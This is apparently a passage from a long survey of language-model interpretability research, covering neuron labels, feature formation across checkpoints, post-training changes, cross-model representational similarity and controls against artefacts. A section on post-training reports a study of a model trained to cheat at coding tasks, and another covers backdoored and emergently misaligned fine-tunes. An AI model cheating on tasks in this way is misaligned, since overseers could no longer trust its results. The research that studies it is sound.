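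inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of neurons kept (the complement of 92.2%) depends on what one counts. The tested model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. If one includes the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons in their test. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the active neurons together and removed the weakest, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

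Neurons inside experts can look unusually selective because the router has already sorted the tokens, so an expert may receive only a narrow range of text. Selective here means that a neuron's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not hold there.

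### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Several researchers doubt that readable neurons would change much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

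Most of these reactions came before the two technical studies of November, which provide evidence that the essay was more than a hunch but do less to address Hilton's point. It can be true both that 90% of neurons have one main job and that 0.01% of the workings are understood, because labelling each part does not explain what the parts do together. Cammarata accepts that the essay is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Combinations did matter in the network that learned modular addition. Nanda and colleagues understood its method only when they worked out how its parts fitted together.

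The choice of test texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that people want to understand models mainly to anticipate unexpected behaviour. An explanation should therefore predict what a model does in new situations better than a person who has only read the prompt. testingthewaters also asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests harder ones, including random words, jailbreaks, system prompts, and sequences with a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt. An average rise in loss of 2.9% could hide a much larger rise on such texts, because they make up a tiny part of ordinary data.

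### What remains of superposition

Labeling every neuron would not fully explain the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total, and all of them add their output vectors to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. No one could work out from the final sum alone which neurons had produced it. Recording each neuron's activation as the model runs avoids this problem for the feed-forward blocks. But the sum also contains the embedding and what attention has brought from other positions, and neuron labels do not describe these directly.

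In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition probably occurs in the stream but not among the neurons, at least in well-trained models that use nearly all their capacity. The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. If the neurons were also in superposition, interference would add too much noise, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also points to results from VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which showed fewer active components in the feed-forward blocks than there were neurons.

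If this is right, Cammarata's conclusion about neurons is compatible with most of what Elhage and colleagues proposed about hidden states. It might also explain why researchers can remove so many weak activations with little effect on the model's performance. Every neuron reads the stream through dot products, so it responds slightly to any vector that overlaps with the ones it detects. Some of its weak activity may just be this interference.

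## When do representations form during training, and do separate runs form the same ones?

Neuron labels, probes and dictionaries describe a model at one moment, usually after training has ended. Researchers study how its hidden states developed by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that the developers saved during training. They run the same texts through each checkpoint and compare the hidden states. Commercial developers mostly keep their checkpoints private, so much of this work relies on small open models, especially Pythia, a family of models released for the study of training.

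A feature's direction can change during training. If a feature lies along (1, 0) at an early checkpoint and (0, 1) at a later one, a probe fitted to the early checkpoint will miss it in the later one. Researchers therefore often identify a feature by the tokens it is active on. They either train one crosscoder on several checkpoints or train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint and match the entries afterwards.

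### Learning which verb form to use

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Each crosscoder learned 16,384 features from the middle-layer hidden states of two or three checkpoints. The researchers wanted to know which features help a model make a verb agree with its subject, so they used test sentences in which one next word is right and another is wrong, such as "are" and "is" after "the women". For each sentence they calculated

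m = log p(wrong word) − log p(right word)

effect of a feature = m with the feature set to zero − m with the feature intact

A positive effect means that the feature was helping. Bayazit and colleagues then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total size of a feature's effects. If setting a feature to zero changes m by 0.1 in the first checkpoint, 0.2 in the second and 0.7 in the third, the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%. The researchers estimated the effects from gradients instead of setting each feature to zero in turn, so the shares are approximate.

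Pythia's accuracy was close to chance after 128 million tokens of training and above 90% after 4 billion. It then stayed about level until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but the features the model used kept changing.

| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| The fragment "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
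| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Early on, the model relied heavily on features for particular word fragments. Features for whole grammatical classes took over later, some of them long after accuracy had levelled off. OLMo showed a similar trend over 3 trillion tokens. Features can keep changing after accuracy levels off because accuracy on such a test depends only on which of two words has the higher probability. The training loss depends on the exact probability of every token in every kind of text, so a model can keep lowering it by reorganising features that already give the right verb.

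Some of the evidence for the trend is weaker than it looks in the table. People labelled the features by reading the texts that activated them most, and features from early checkpoints are generally harder to interpret. The reported decline combines fragment detectors with features that nobody could label, and some of those might have had a grammatical role that the annotators missed. The crosscoders also covered only the middle layer, so a feature that seems to appear late may have existed earlier in training in another layer.

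In BLOOM, features for different languages partly merged during training. After 6 billion tokens, the model had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English, and most features shared by several languages were for punctuation. Later checkpoints had shared features for more complex constructions, including one for adjectives followed by prepositions. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap in the ten most important features for number agreement dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens before rising well above its original level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the others, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets. A Hindi verb can agree with its object as well as its subject, so separate features may suit the language better.

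*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern across layers using a different measure, the intrinsic dimension around individual hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which nearby states differ. It tests how well linguistic properties of the text predict this number at successive checkpoints of Pythia and Apertus, another open model. In both models, surface properties mattered most in early layers, while properties of nouns and sentence structure mattered more in middle and late ones. The earliest Apertus checkpoint already had this pattern, and later training mainly changed the relative importance of the properties. Pythia's checkpoints show the pattern emerging. The two series cover different parts of training, so they cannot establish whether the pattern emerges at the same point in both models.

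### The abrupt arrival of induction heads

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied the best-known example of a sudden change in training, the formation of attention heads that complete repeated sequences. These are called induction heads. If a text mentions someone called Marla Quint and later repeats "Marla", they make "Quint" more likely to come next, even if the name never occurred in the training data.

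The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. At the first "Quint", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and records in the hidden state that it was "Marla". At the second "Marla", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "Quint" and copies it into the current hidden state, which raises the logit for "Quint". A one-layer transformer cannot build the mechanism this way because the induction head has to read what the earlier head wrote.

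Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in a short window early in training. In the same window, models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and a small bump appeared in the training loss curve. A plausible reason for the suddenness is that each half of the mechanism is of little use for this purpose without the other, so there is little pressure to build either half until some of the other exists. In small attention-only models, interventions showed that induction heads accounted for most of the improvement in prediction. In larger models, the evidence was mainly that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement.

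### Features that form in the first 1% of training

More recent work suggests that early training is unusual for other features too. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of two Pythia models (160 million and 410 million parameters) at seven checkpoints. They treated autoencoder entries from successive checkpoints as the same feature if their activity on a fixed sample of 20,000 tokens correlated at 0.5 or higher.

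The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. At Pythia's two million tokens per step, those steps cover about 2 billion tokens, which is within the period in which Bayazit and colleagues saw the larger Pythia model learn verb agreement. About 50 features in each model, which Stecher and colleagues call the carrier scaffold, then stayed recognisable through at least four of the six later checkpoints. In the smaller model, 73% of them were present at step 1,000, when the model's loss was still above 5 (it ended at about 2.9). Around a third were weakly active before training began, because even a random network responds more to some tokens than to others.

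To test whether the long-lived features matter more, the researchers removed them from all four layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. For comparison, they did the same with a similar number of equally broad but shorter-lived features, and with a similar number of narrow ones.

| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160M model | Rise in loss, 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 0.90 | 0.52 |
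| Broad but shorter-lived | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow | −0.01 | 0.24 |

In the smaller model, the uncertainty ranges for the first two rows overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90), so long-lived features are clearly more important only in the larger model. There, however, narrow features mattered more than broad, shorter-lived ones, which does not fit a simple hierarchy with broad features at its base. Much of the damage also came from features that track the boundaries between bytes rather than features with a meaning people would recognise.

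A second experiment examined separately which tokens a feature is active on and the direction in which it changes the hidden state. By step 1,000, the pattern of activity was largely settled, but the directions were little closer to their final values than random ones would be. When Stecher and colleagues put the directions from step 1,000 into the finished dictionaries, the loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when they removed the features. Most of training therefore changed how the model represented distinctions it had begun to make very early.

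Some features could seem to appear or disappear between checkpoints only because the autoencoders differ. Paulo and Belrose found that separate autoencoders learn different sets of features even from the same finished model. This explanation is less likely for the long-lived features, because separate autoencoders kept finding them. The study also counted only features that were active on at least one token in 200, which excludes most names and specialised concepts. Its results are compatible with Bayazit and colleagues' finding that a model keeps acquiring grammatical features after its accuracy levels off, since common features can form early while more specific ones keep forming later.

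### Post-training brings the reply forward

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any kind of text, and post-training teaches it to reply as an assistant. An early comparison suggests that much of the base model's structure survives post-training. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that autoencoders trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B rebuilt the chat versions' hidden states surprisingly well, and vice versa. The autoencoders did not transfer for Gemma v1 2B, and they failed on states that were unusually long vectors, such as those at the start of a text, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. If an autoencoder still works after post-training, the model probably uses many of the same directions, though it may use them at different moments.

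*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found such a change in timing. Anthropic's researchers gave a base model and its post-trained version the same messages, in which a user reported taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol. They applied the J-lens to both models at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything. The post-trained model's readout contained "safe" and "maximum" for the 1,000 mg dose, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the 8,000 mg dose. The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

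The researchers saw the same pattern in nine messages that mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Words like "sorry" and "grief" were prominent in both models during the reply, and both models' replies expressed sympathy. But in the post-trained model, these words tended to rank at or near the top of the readout from its hidden states while it was still processing the user's message.

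A likely reason is that post-training leaves the user's words out of the loss. During pretraining, the hidden state at each of those words has to help predict the user's next word. Without that requirement, training can shape the same states to help with the reply, since the model uses them through attention when it writes the reply. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis. Their sets of prompts were small, and they chose in advance which words would count as a reaction. The base model might also represent the dangerous dose in some form that the J-lens cannot show.

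Post-training also seems to add reactions to the assistant's own behaviour. When the post-trained model had to play one of 40 other characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" were often prominent at the token that opens its reply. They never ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. In another test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then wrote the start of its reply, giving the option it had not preferred. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout immediately afterwards, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. When the opening was a factual error or a mistake about someone else's preference, the model argued for the error only 3% of the time.

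Both models were told to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, but the concept nearly always appeared in the readout. Words beginning with "fail" then appeared in 93% of trials with the post-trained model and 17% with the base model, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively describe this as a trace of metacognition, an assessment of the model's own thinking. They did not show that the lapse caused the words to appear. The instruction to suppress a thought might have been enough, since people often write about failing to do so.

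### Which stage of post-training made the difference?

Post-training usually has several stages, and checkpoints saved between them can show where a representation came from. The same study examined a model that other researchers had deliberately taught to cheat at programming tasks. Those researchers first trained the model on artificial documents describing ways to cheat. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and the model learned to cheat on many of them. Finally, they gave it safety training.

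Anthropic's team gave the checkpoints 40 ordinary programming requests, started each reply with "I", and applied the J-lens at that word. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were essentially absent in a comparison model that had seen none of this training. These words were already prominent after training on the artificial documents alone, before the model had received any reward for cheating. Reinforcement learning made them more prominent, and safety training reduced them but did not remove them.

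These words may not reflect an intention at the first of those stages. Training on documents about cheating could make a model represent the topic whenever it processes code, just as Nanda suspected that the hidden-aim model might represent its aim everywhere. The words did not appear on requests unrelated to programming, so the association was limited to the subject of the documents. They could still reflect either a plan or just the topic.

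### Fine-tuning reuses what is already there

Training on a narrow set of examples may build new features or attach old ones to new situations. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned open models with its counterpart in the base version. Some of the models had a backdoor, an unusual behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which harmful training examples on one subject lead to bad behaviour on many others, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output seems unrelated to the trait.

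Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This makes sense if a neuron is a steering vector that is applied only under a certain condition. Small changes to the weights can alter when existing vectors are applied, whereas a new function would require both a new condition and an output that later layers can already use. The result comes from models trained to have one unusual behaviour, so it may not extend to full post-training, which changes far more.

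Reuse could also explain why separate fine-tunings sometimes produce similar changes inside a model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds on earlier findings that independently fine-tuned models share similar directions associated with misalignment. The training sets in this research contain harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. To find which attention heads contribute to the direction, the researchers put each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model's computation. Three of the five heads that contributed most were in the same places in every fine-tuned model. On fixed responses, one model's activations at these heads could also partly replace another's. Fine-tuning on different kinds of harmful advice therefore seems to have used some of the same components.

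### How much is left to chance?

Fine-tuned models inherit much from their base model, so their similarity is little evidence of what retraining the base model from different random weights would produce. In the modular addition networks, for example, someone who knew the task could have predicted the circles but not the particular frequencies, which depended partly on the random starting weights.

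Early comparisons of image networks and other models led to a similar distinction. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) cites research on networks trained from different random seeds, which found that individual neurons rarely matched one to one, although groups of neurons spanned some of the same subspaces. In 2023, Anthropic described the features in its small language models as "largely universal between different models". This claim is stronger than the findings about neurons but consistent with them, because two networks can represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons.

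Dictionaries cannot easily show whether separate training runs of a large model form the same representations, because two dictionaries can differ even when they come from the same model. Many researchers therefore compare models through the relations among their vectors, without first splitting those vectors into features.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different training goals or learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, text and photographs are two sets of shadows of the same objects, and sufficiently capable networks would learn similar relations among those objects from either set.

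To test this, researchers need a measure of similarity that ignores the choice of axes and works for hidden states of different lengths. The usual solution is to ask how the vectors within each model relate to one another. For every pair of words, one calculates the cosine similarity between the two words' vectors. This gives each model a table, and the measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares the tables:

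CKA = sum over word pairs of A(s, t) × B(s, t) / (|A| |B|)

A(s, t) is the similarity of words s and t in the first model, and B(s, t) is their similarity in the second. |A| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A, and |B| is the same for B. Suppose three models have the following similarity tables.

| Pair of words | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, puppy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
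| dog, carburettor | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| puppy, carburettor | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Models A and B score 0.76 / (0.927 × 0.831) ≈ 0.99. Models A and C score only 0.26, because C places "dog" next to "carburettor". Rotating all the vectors in one model would not change its table or its score. In practice, researchers first subtract the average vector. They also correct for a bias in small samples, so that unrelated tables score zero on average.

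Murphy and Brostow applied this measure to 23 language models, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, from five families: Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3. They tested whether changes to hidden states affect the models' outputs in similar ways, rather than comparing the states alone. For each of 1,456 English words, they took the J-lens vector, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then used these vectors to compare models, counting only pairs from different families.

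| What the comparison covers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors with the words shuffled | 0.002 |
| J-lens vectors in the first block | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors after replacing the trained layers with random ones | 0.57 |
| Unembedding rows alone | 0.64 |
| J-lens vectors at 87% of the depth | 0.78 |

The rise from 0.50 to 0.78 exaggerates how much the trained layers contribute to the agreement. A J-lens vector is an unembedding row carried back through the layers, and the unembeddings of different models already agree at 0.64 over this shared vocabulary. Only the difference between 0.64 and 0.78 can therefore be credited to the trained layers. In the first block the similarity is lower than for the unembeddings alone, presumably because the vectors there have been carried back through almost the entire network, including whatever is peculiar to each model.

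Murphy and Brostow checked whether the remaining agreement was real. After they statistically removed whatever the unembeddings could predict, similarity still rose with depth, from 0.40 to 0.54. Removing information about which words tend to occur together left late-layer similarity at 0.72, so the models share more than word associations. The similarity of the hidden states themselves was 0.76, or 0.88 after limiting extreme values. By this measure, the models are about as similar in how their states influence words as in the states themselves.

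Elie Bakouch's exploratory project, *J-space, open models*, gives some idea of how far 0.78 is from a perfect match. Bakouch let an AI agent run the experiments on open models and write up nearly all of the results, and warns that a specialist might find fault with the experiments' design. Two different models scored about 0.5 to 0.7 at the same relative depth, while two separate estimates from one model scored about 0.997. If those figures are right, most of the gap reflects real differences between models, and very little comes from errors in estimating the J-lens.

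### One rotation between two models

If two models arrange words in the same shape, a single rotation should map one arrangement onto the other. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "puppy" is (0.8, 0.6) in one model, while in the other they are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Rotating the first model's points by 90 degrees counterclockwise gives the second model's points. If "cat" is (0.6, 0.8) in the first model, the same rotation predicts that it should be (−0.8, 0.6) in the second.

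Murphy and Brostow fitted such rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others, using 56 pairings of 17 models. They rotated a test word's vector from one model into another, added it to the second model's hidden states, and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. For example, steering a model towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburettor". They then compared these changes with those produced by the second model's own vector for the word.

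After rotation, the two sets of side effects had a correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late layers. The best linear map, which could also stretch and skew the vectors, reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92% of the linear map's score in both cases. A rotation fitted on mismatched words did not align the two sets, and even an unrestricted linear map between the models' unembeddings reached only 0.68.

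The 92% figure is a comparison between two imperfect maps, so it does not mean that the models are 92% alike. When Murphy and Brostow steered two models with each model's own vectors, the side effects in the two models correlated at only about 0.45. A rotated vector can do roughly what the second model's own vector does, even though the two models respond rather differently to the same word.

It is still surprising that a rotation works so well. The freedom to rotate a transformer's hidden states explains why separate models end up with different axes, but training to predict tokens does not by itself guarantee that their representations differ only by a rotation. In theory, one could be a stretched version of the other. Murphy and Brostow point out that normalisation fixes the angles within each model, because stretching the residual stream would change what the normalised layers receive.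 This does not force two models to have the same angles. When the researchers replaced normalisation with another function in a small image model, the rotation worked just as well relative to the best linear map. They tentatively attribute this to the Platonic hypothesis, that both models have recovered the same relations from the same world, but they have not tested that explanation.

The researchers also tested the method between text and images. They took the difference between the representations of "elephant" and "dog" in the text-only Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it and added it to the image states of Qwen3-VL-2B, which then described a photo of a dog as an elephant. When they altered the states for one half of a two-part picture, the model named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. Because Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, the result does not show that training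 on images alone would lead to the same structure.

Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained only to assign photos to 1,000 numbered categories, without any text. A word's vector, taken from a language model and rotated into a classifier's space, raised the odds of the matching category about 20-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vector, and about two-thirds of it also applied to closely related categories. The intended category rose more than any closely related category in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The shared structure therefore conveyed the general kind of object much better than the exact one.

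### Objections to the hypothesis

Common similarity scores can overstate how much models agree. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued in 2026 that these scores tend to rise with a network's size for purely statistical reasons. After correcting for this, they found that models still agreed about which items are close neighbours, but much of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappeared. They called this more modest view of convergence "Aristotelian". Murphy and Brostow partly addressed the problem by using a corrected score and a comparison with shuffled words, and a separate measure based on nearest neighbours supported their main result.

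In their own data, though, late-layer similarity rose with model size only up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off. The Gemma-3 models were also less similar to the rest, at 0.66 to 0.71. If scale alone drove models towards one representation of reality, the largest models should have kept growing more alike.

The training goal also appears to matter. DINO image models learn from unlabeled pictures. Their hidden states resemble those of other models, but when Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier and computed J-lens vectors, these agreed with language models less than vectors from random layers did. The agreement also fell as the DINO models grew. The image classifiers that did align with language models had learned categories that people chose and named, so part of what they share with language models may come from how people sort the world.

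Language models have even more in common, since developers train them on large, heavily overlapping collections of text, with the same objective and nearly the same architecture. One would expect similar representations under those conditions, whether or not the models are converging on reality. The test words were also a favourable sample, because each had to be fairly common and a single token in all five families' vocabularies. Agreement about "dog" and "elephant" doesn't show how similarly two models represent a rare disease or an obscure village, which may have appeared only a few times in each model's training data.

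## How can a real finding be told from an artefact?

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks is prone to the same kind of mistake. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

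### Explanations of random networks

Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the problem with BERT, an older language model from Google. They trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the average hidden state at each layer, and the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. They then gave BERT new random weights 100 times, trained the same probes on each version, and calculated

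p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of the 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is about 0.01, and luck is an unlikely explanation. In this experiment, no layer of the trained model differed significantly from the random versions, although the later layers were starting to outperform them.

Random networks do so well because they keep information about their input. Every occurrence of "dreadful" starts as the same vector, and random layers change that vector in roughly the same way each time. The average hidden state therefore still reflects the words in a review, and those are often enough to guess whether the reviewer liked the film.

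A test with place names gave a more mixed result. In the small model Pythia-160M, a linear map from the trained embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers on top of those embeddings lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so near the end of the network, but much of what a probe would find in them was already in the embedding table.

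Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported the corresponding result for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights of the same mean and variance. They trained dictionaries on 100 million tokens of hidden states from each version. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 entries from each dictionary and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them. In many settings, descriptions of entries from random models scored about as well as those from trained models, especially for the larger models. When they instead gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, scores fell almost to chance.

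One dictionary entry from a model with random weights responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", in "Tony Stark" and in a company's name. It is easy to label accurately, but the label describes only the input. If a state is a sum of a few active features, h = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wh = (WD)z. This is a sum of the same features with new directions, so a dictionary can still find them, which is why such entries survive random layers.

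Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguished trained models from random ones. In trained models, dictionary entries responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while in random models they responded to only one or a few. The usual score doesn't reflect this difference, so a high score is poor evidence that a dictionary has captured something the model learned, although some dictionaries may have done so.

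Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. They fixed its directions at random values, kept them close to random starting values, or fixed the encoder that determines when each entry is active. The table compares these restricted dictionaries with fully trained ones.

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
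| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One restricted version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from where it started, so "restricted" doesn't always mean "random". Random directions are almost perpendicular in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, so a turn of that size allows a good deal of learning. Even so, tests that barely separate the two columns cannot show that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

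### What each control rules out

Comparing a trained model with a random network tests whether the architecture and the input alone explain a result. Randomising the layers but keeping the trained embeddings shows what the trained layers add, while randomising all the weights shows what training as a whole adds. Neither comparison shows whether the model uses the information found in its hidden states.

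A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can generally separate up to 4,097 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels, so a perfect score on them is little evidence of a real finding. A researcher can shuffle the labels, train a second probe on them and compare how well the two probes score on new examples. If the first does no better than the second, its score is no evidence that the hidden states encode what the labels describe. But a fear probe that only detects the word "afraid" would pass this test, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the word as well as to fear.

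To catch that mistake, researchers need a baseline that uses only the visible text, such as a classifier that counts words or measures the length of an answer. If the baseline is as accurate as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the model represents anything more abstract. The model may still have an abstract representation that coincides with the wording. Researchers can find out by using examples in which the meaning changes but the wording barely does, such as the messages about Tylenol in which changing a single digit made the dose dangerous.

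If a researcher splits examples at random into training and test sets, near-copies can end up in both, and a probe can score well by matching them. Holding out whole topics or types of problem for testing prevents this.

Researchers can also develop an explanation from one set of changes to hidden states, then test whether it predicts the effects of other changes. For example, if replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changes Claude's answer about the capital, it should also change its answers about the language and the continent, and it did. This helps to rule out explanations that fit only the experiment they were based on.

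### Two explanations that fit the same network

A finding can pass all these controls even though another explanation fits equally well. Méloux and colleagues give a small example. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

One researcher says that the network works through A, and another says that it works through B. A common way to test such a claim is to set everything outside the proposed mechanism to zero and check that the output stays the same. With B at zero, the output equals A, and with A at zero, it equals B. Both A and B equal X, so both explanations pass. Neither explanation is simpler, because each involves one unit. The table adds two tests that distinguish them.

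| Test | Actual output | Prediction if only A matters | Prediction if only B matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 0, with B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each explanation fails one of the new tests, and only an explanation that includes both units predicts every row. More generally, researchers can score an explanation e by its error over a chosen set of tests:

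error(e) = average over tests q of D(actual behaviour under q, behaviour e predicts under q)

D measures how far apart the two behaviours are. If several explanations share the lowest error, we cannot tell from the tests which is right. More data from the same tests will not help, but new kinds of test can, as in the table. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which tests will distinguish between the explanations, so Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit.

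Duplicate pathways also make deletion experiments misleading. When X is 1, deleting either A or B alone leaves the output at 1, so each unit looks unimportant. In language models, researchers have deleted a component that seemed important and found that the behaviour survived because another pathway could also produce it. They call this the hydra effect.

### When an intervention creates the effect it measures

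Patching and steering change a hidden state, possibly to one the model would never produce itself. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every review, and the output depends only on this number.

A researcher suspects that the direction (1, 1) represents sentiment. To test this, the researcher takes a negative review's state, (−1, 0), and replaces the part along (1, 1) with the corresponding part of a positive review's state, (1, 0). The two states differ by (1, 1) along this direction, so the patched state is (0, 1). The second number has changed from 0 to 1, a value it never takes on a real review, and this changes the output. The experiment therefore seems to show that the model uses sentiment when it does not. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described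 illusions of this kind, in which patching part of a state activates a different pathway.

Setting a number in a hidden state to zero can also give a misleading result. If the number is always between 4 and 6, later layers have learned to work with a value near 5. A zero may disrupt the output even if the variation between 4 and 6 carries no useful information. Replacing the number with its average is a gentler test because it keeps the value in the usual range.

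Researchers who alter a hidden state can reduce the risk of artefacts by comparing the altered state with states from ordinary text, starting with small changes, and trying changes of the same size in random directions. If a random change has the same effect, the result provides little evidence about the chosen direction. Patching in whole states from real inputs also helps, although a state that is normal in one text may be unusual in another.

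### Do hidden states know more than the model says?

Many researchers have argued that language models "know more than they say", meaning that their hidden states contain correct answers that the models don't give. If so, a probe could catch errors that nobody could see in the output. The claim is a good test of these controls because the result depends heavily on what the hidden states are compared with.

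The best-known evidence is in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (2025). Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained a linear classifier on hidden states at the exact tokens of an answer, and it detected errors better than existing methods. They also found that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. Their classifiers generalised only between tasks that required similar skills, which is evidence against a universal signal for truth. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) cites a comparison on factual questions in which scores based on hidden states revealed 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than scores based on token probabilities.

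*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar gap for economic statistics. A linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated the statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common ones. This held for language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. The labelled examples can give the linear model an unfair advantage. If the written estimates are always 20% too low, for example, a few labelled examples would be enough to correct them too. But the hidden states also gave better estimates than the written answers when the researchers trained on other statistics and had no labels for the one being estimated, so such a correction is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

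The meaning of "say" also matters. A model that answers "yes" has computed a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits contain much more information than the word. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested this with their pictures of simple objects. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected factors that affected the answer, such as noise in the image. Linear probes given more of the top logits could also identify an object's size and material when the question had mentioned neither. Information missing from the written answer can therefore still be recovered from the logits, without examining any hidden states.

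### A correct verdict behind the wrong threshold

Villuri and colleagues built a task that separates these possibilities. A model reads premises and a conclusion, then answers YES or NO on whether the conclusion follows from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

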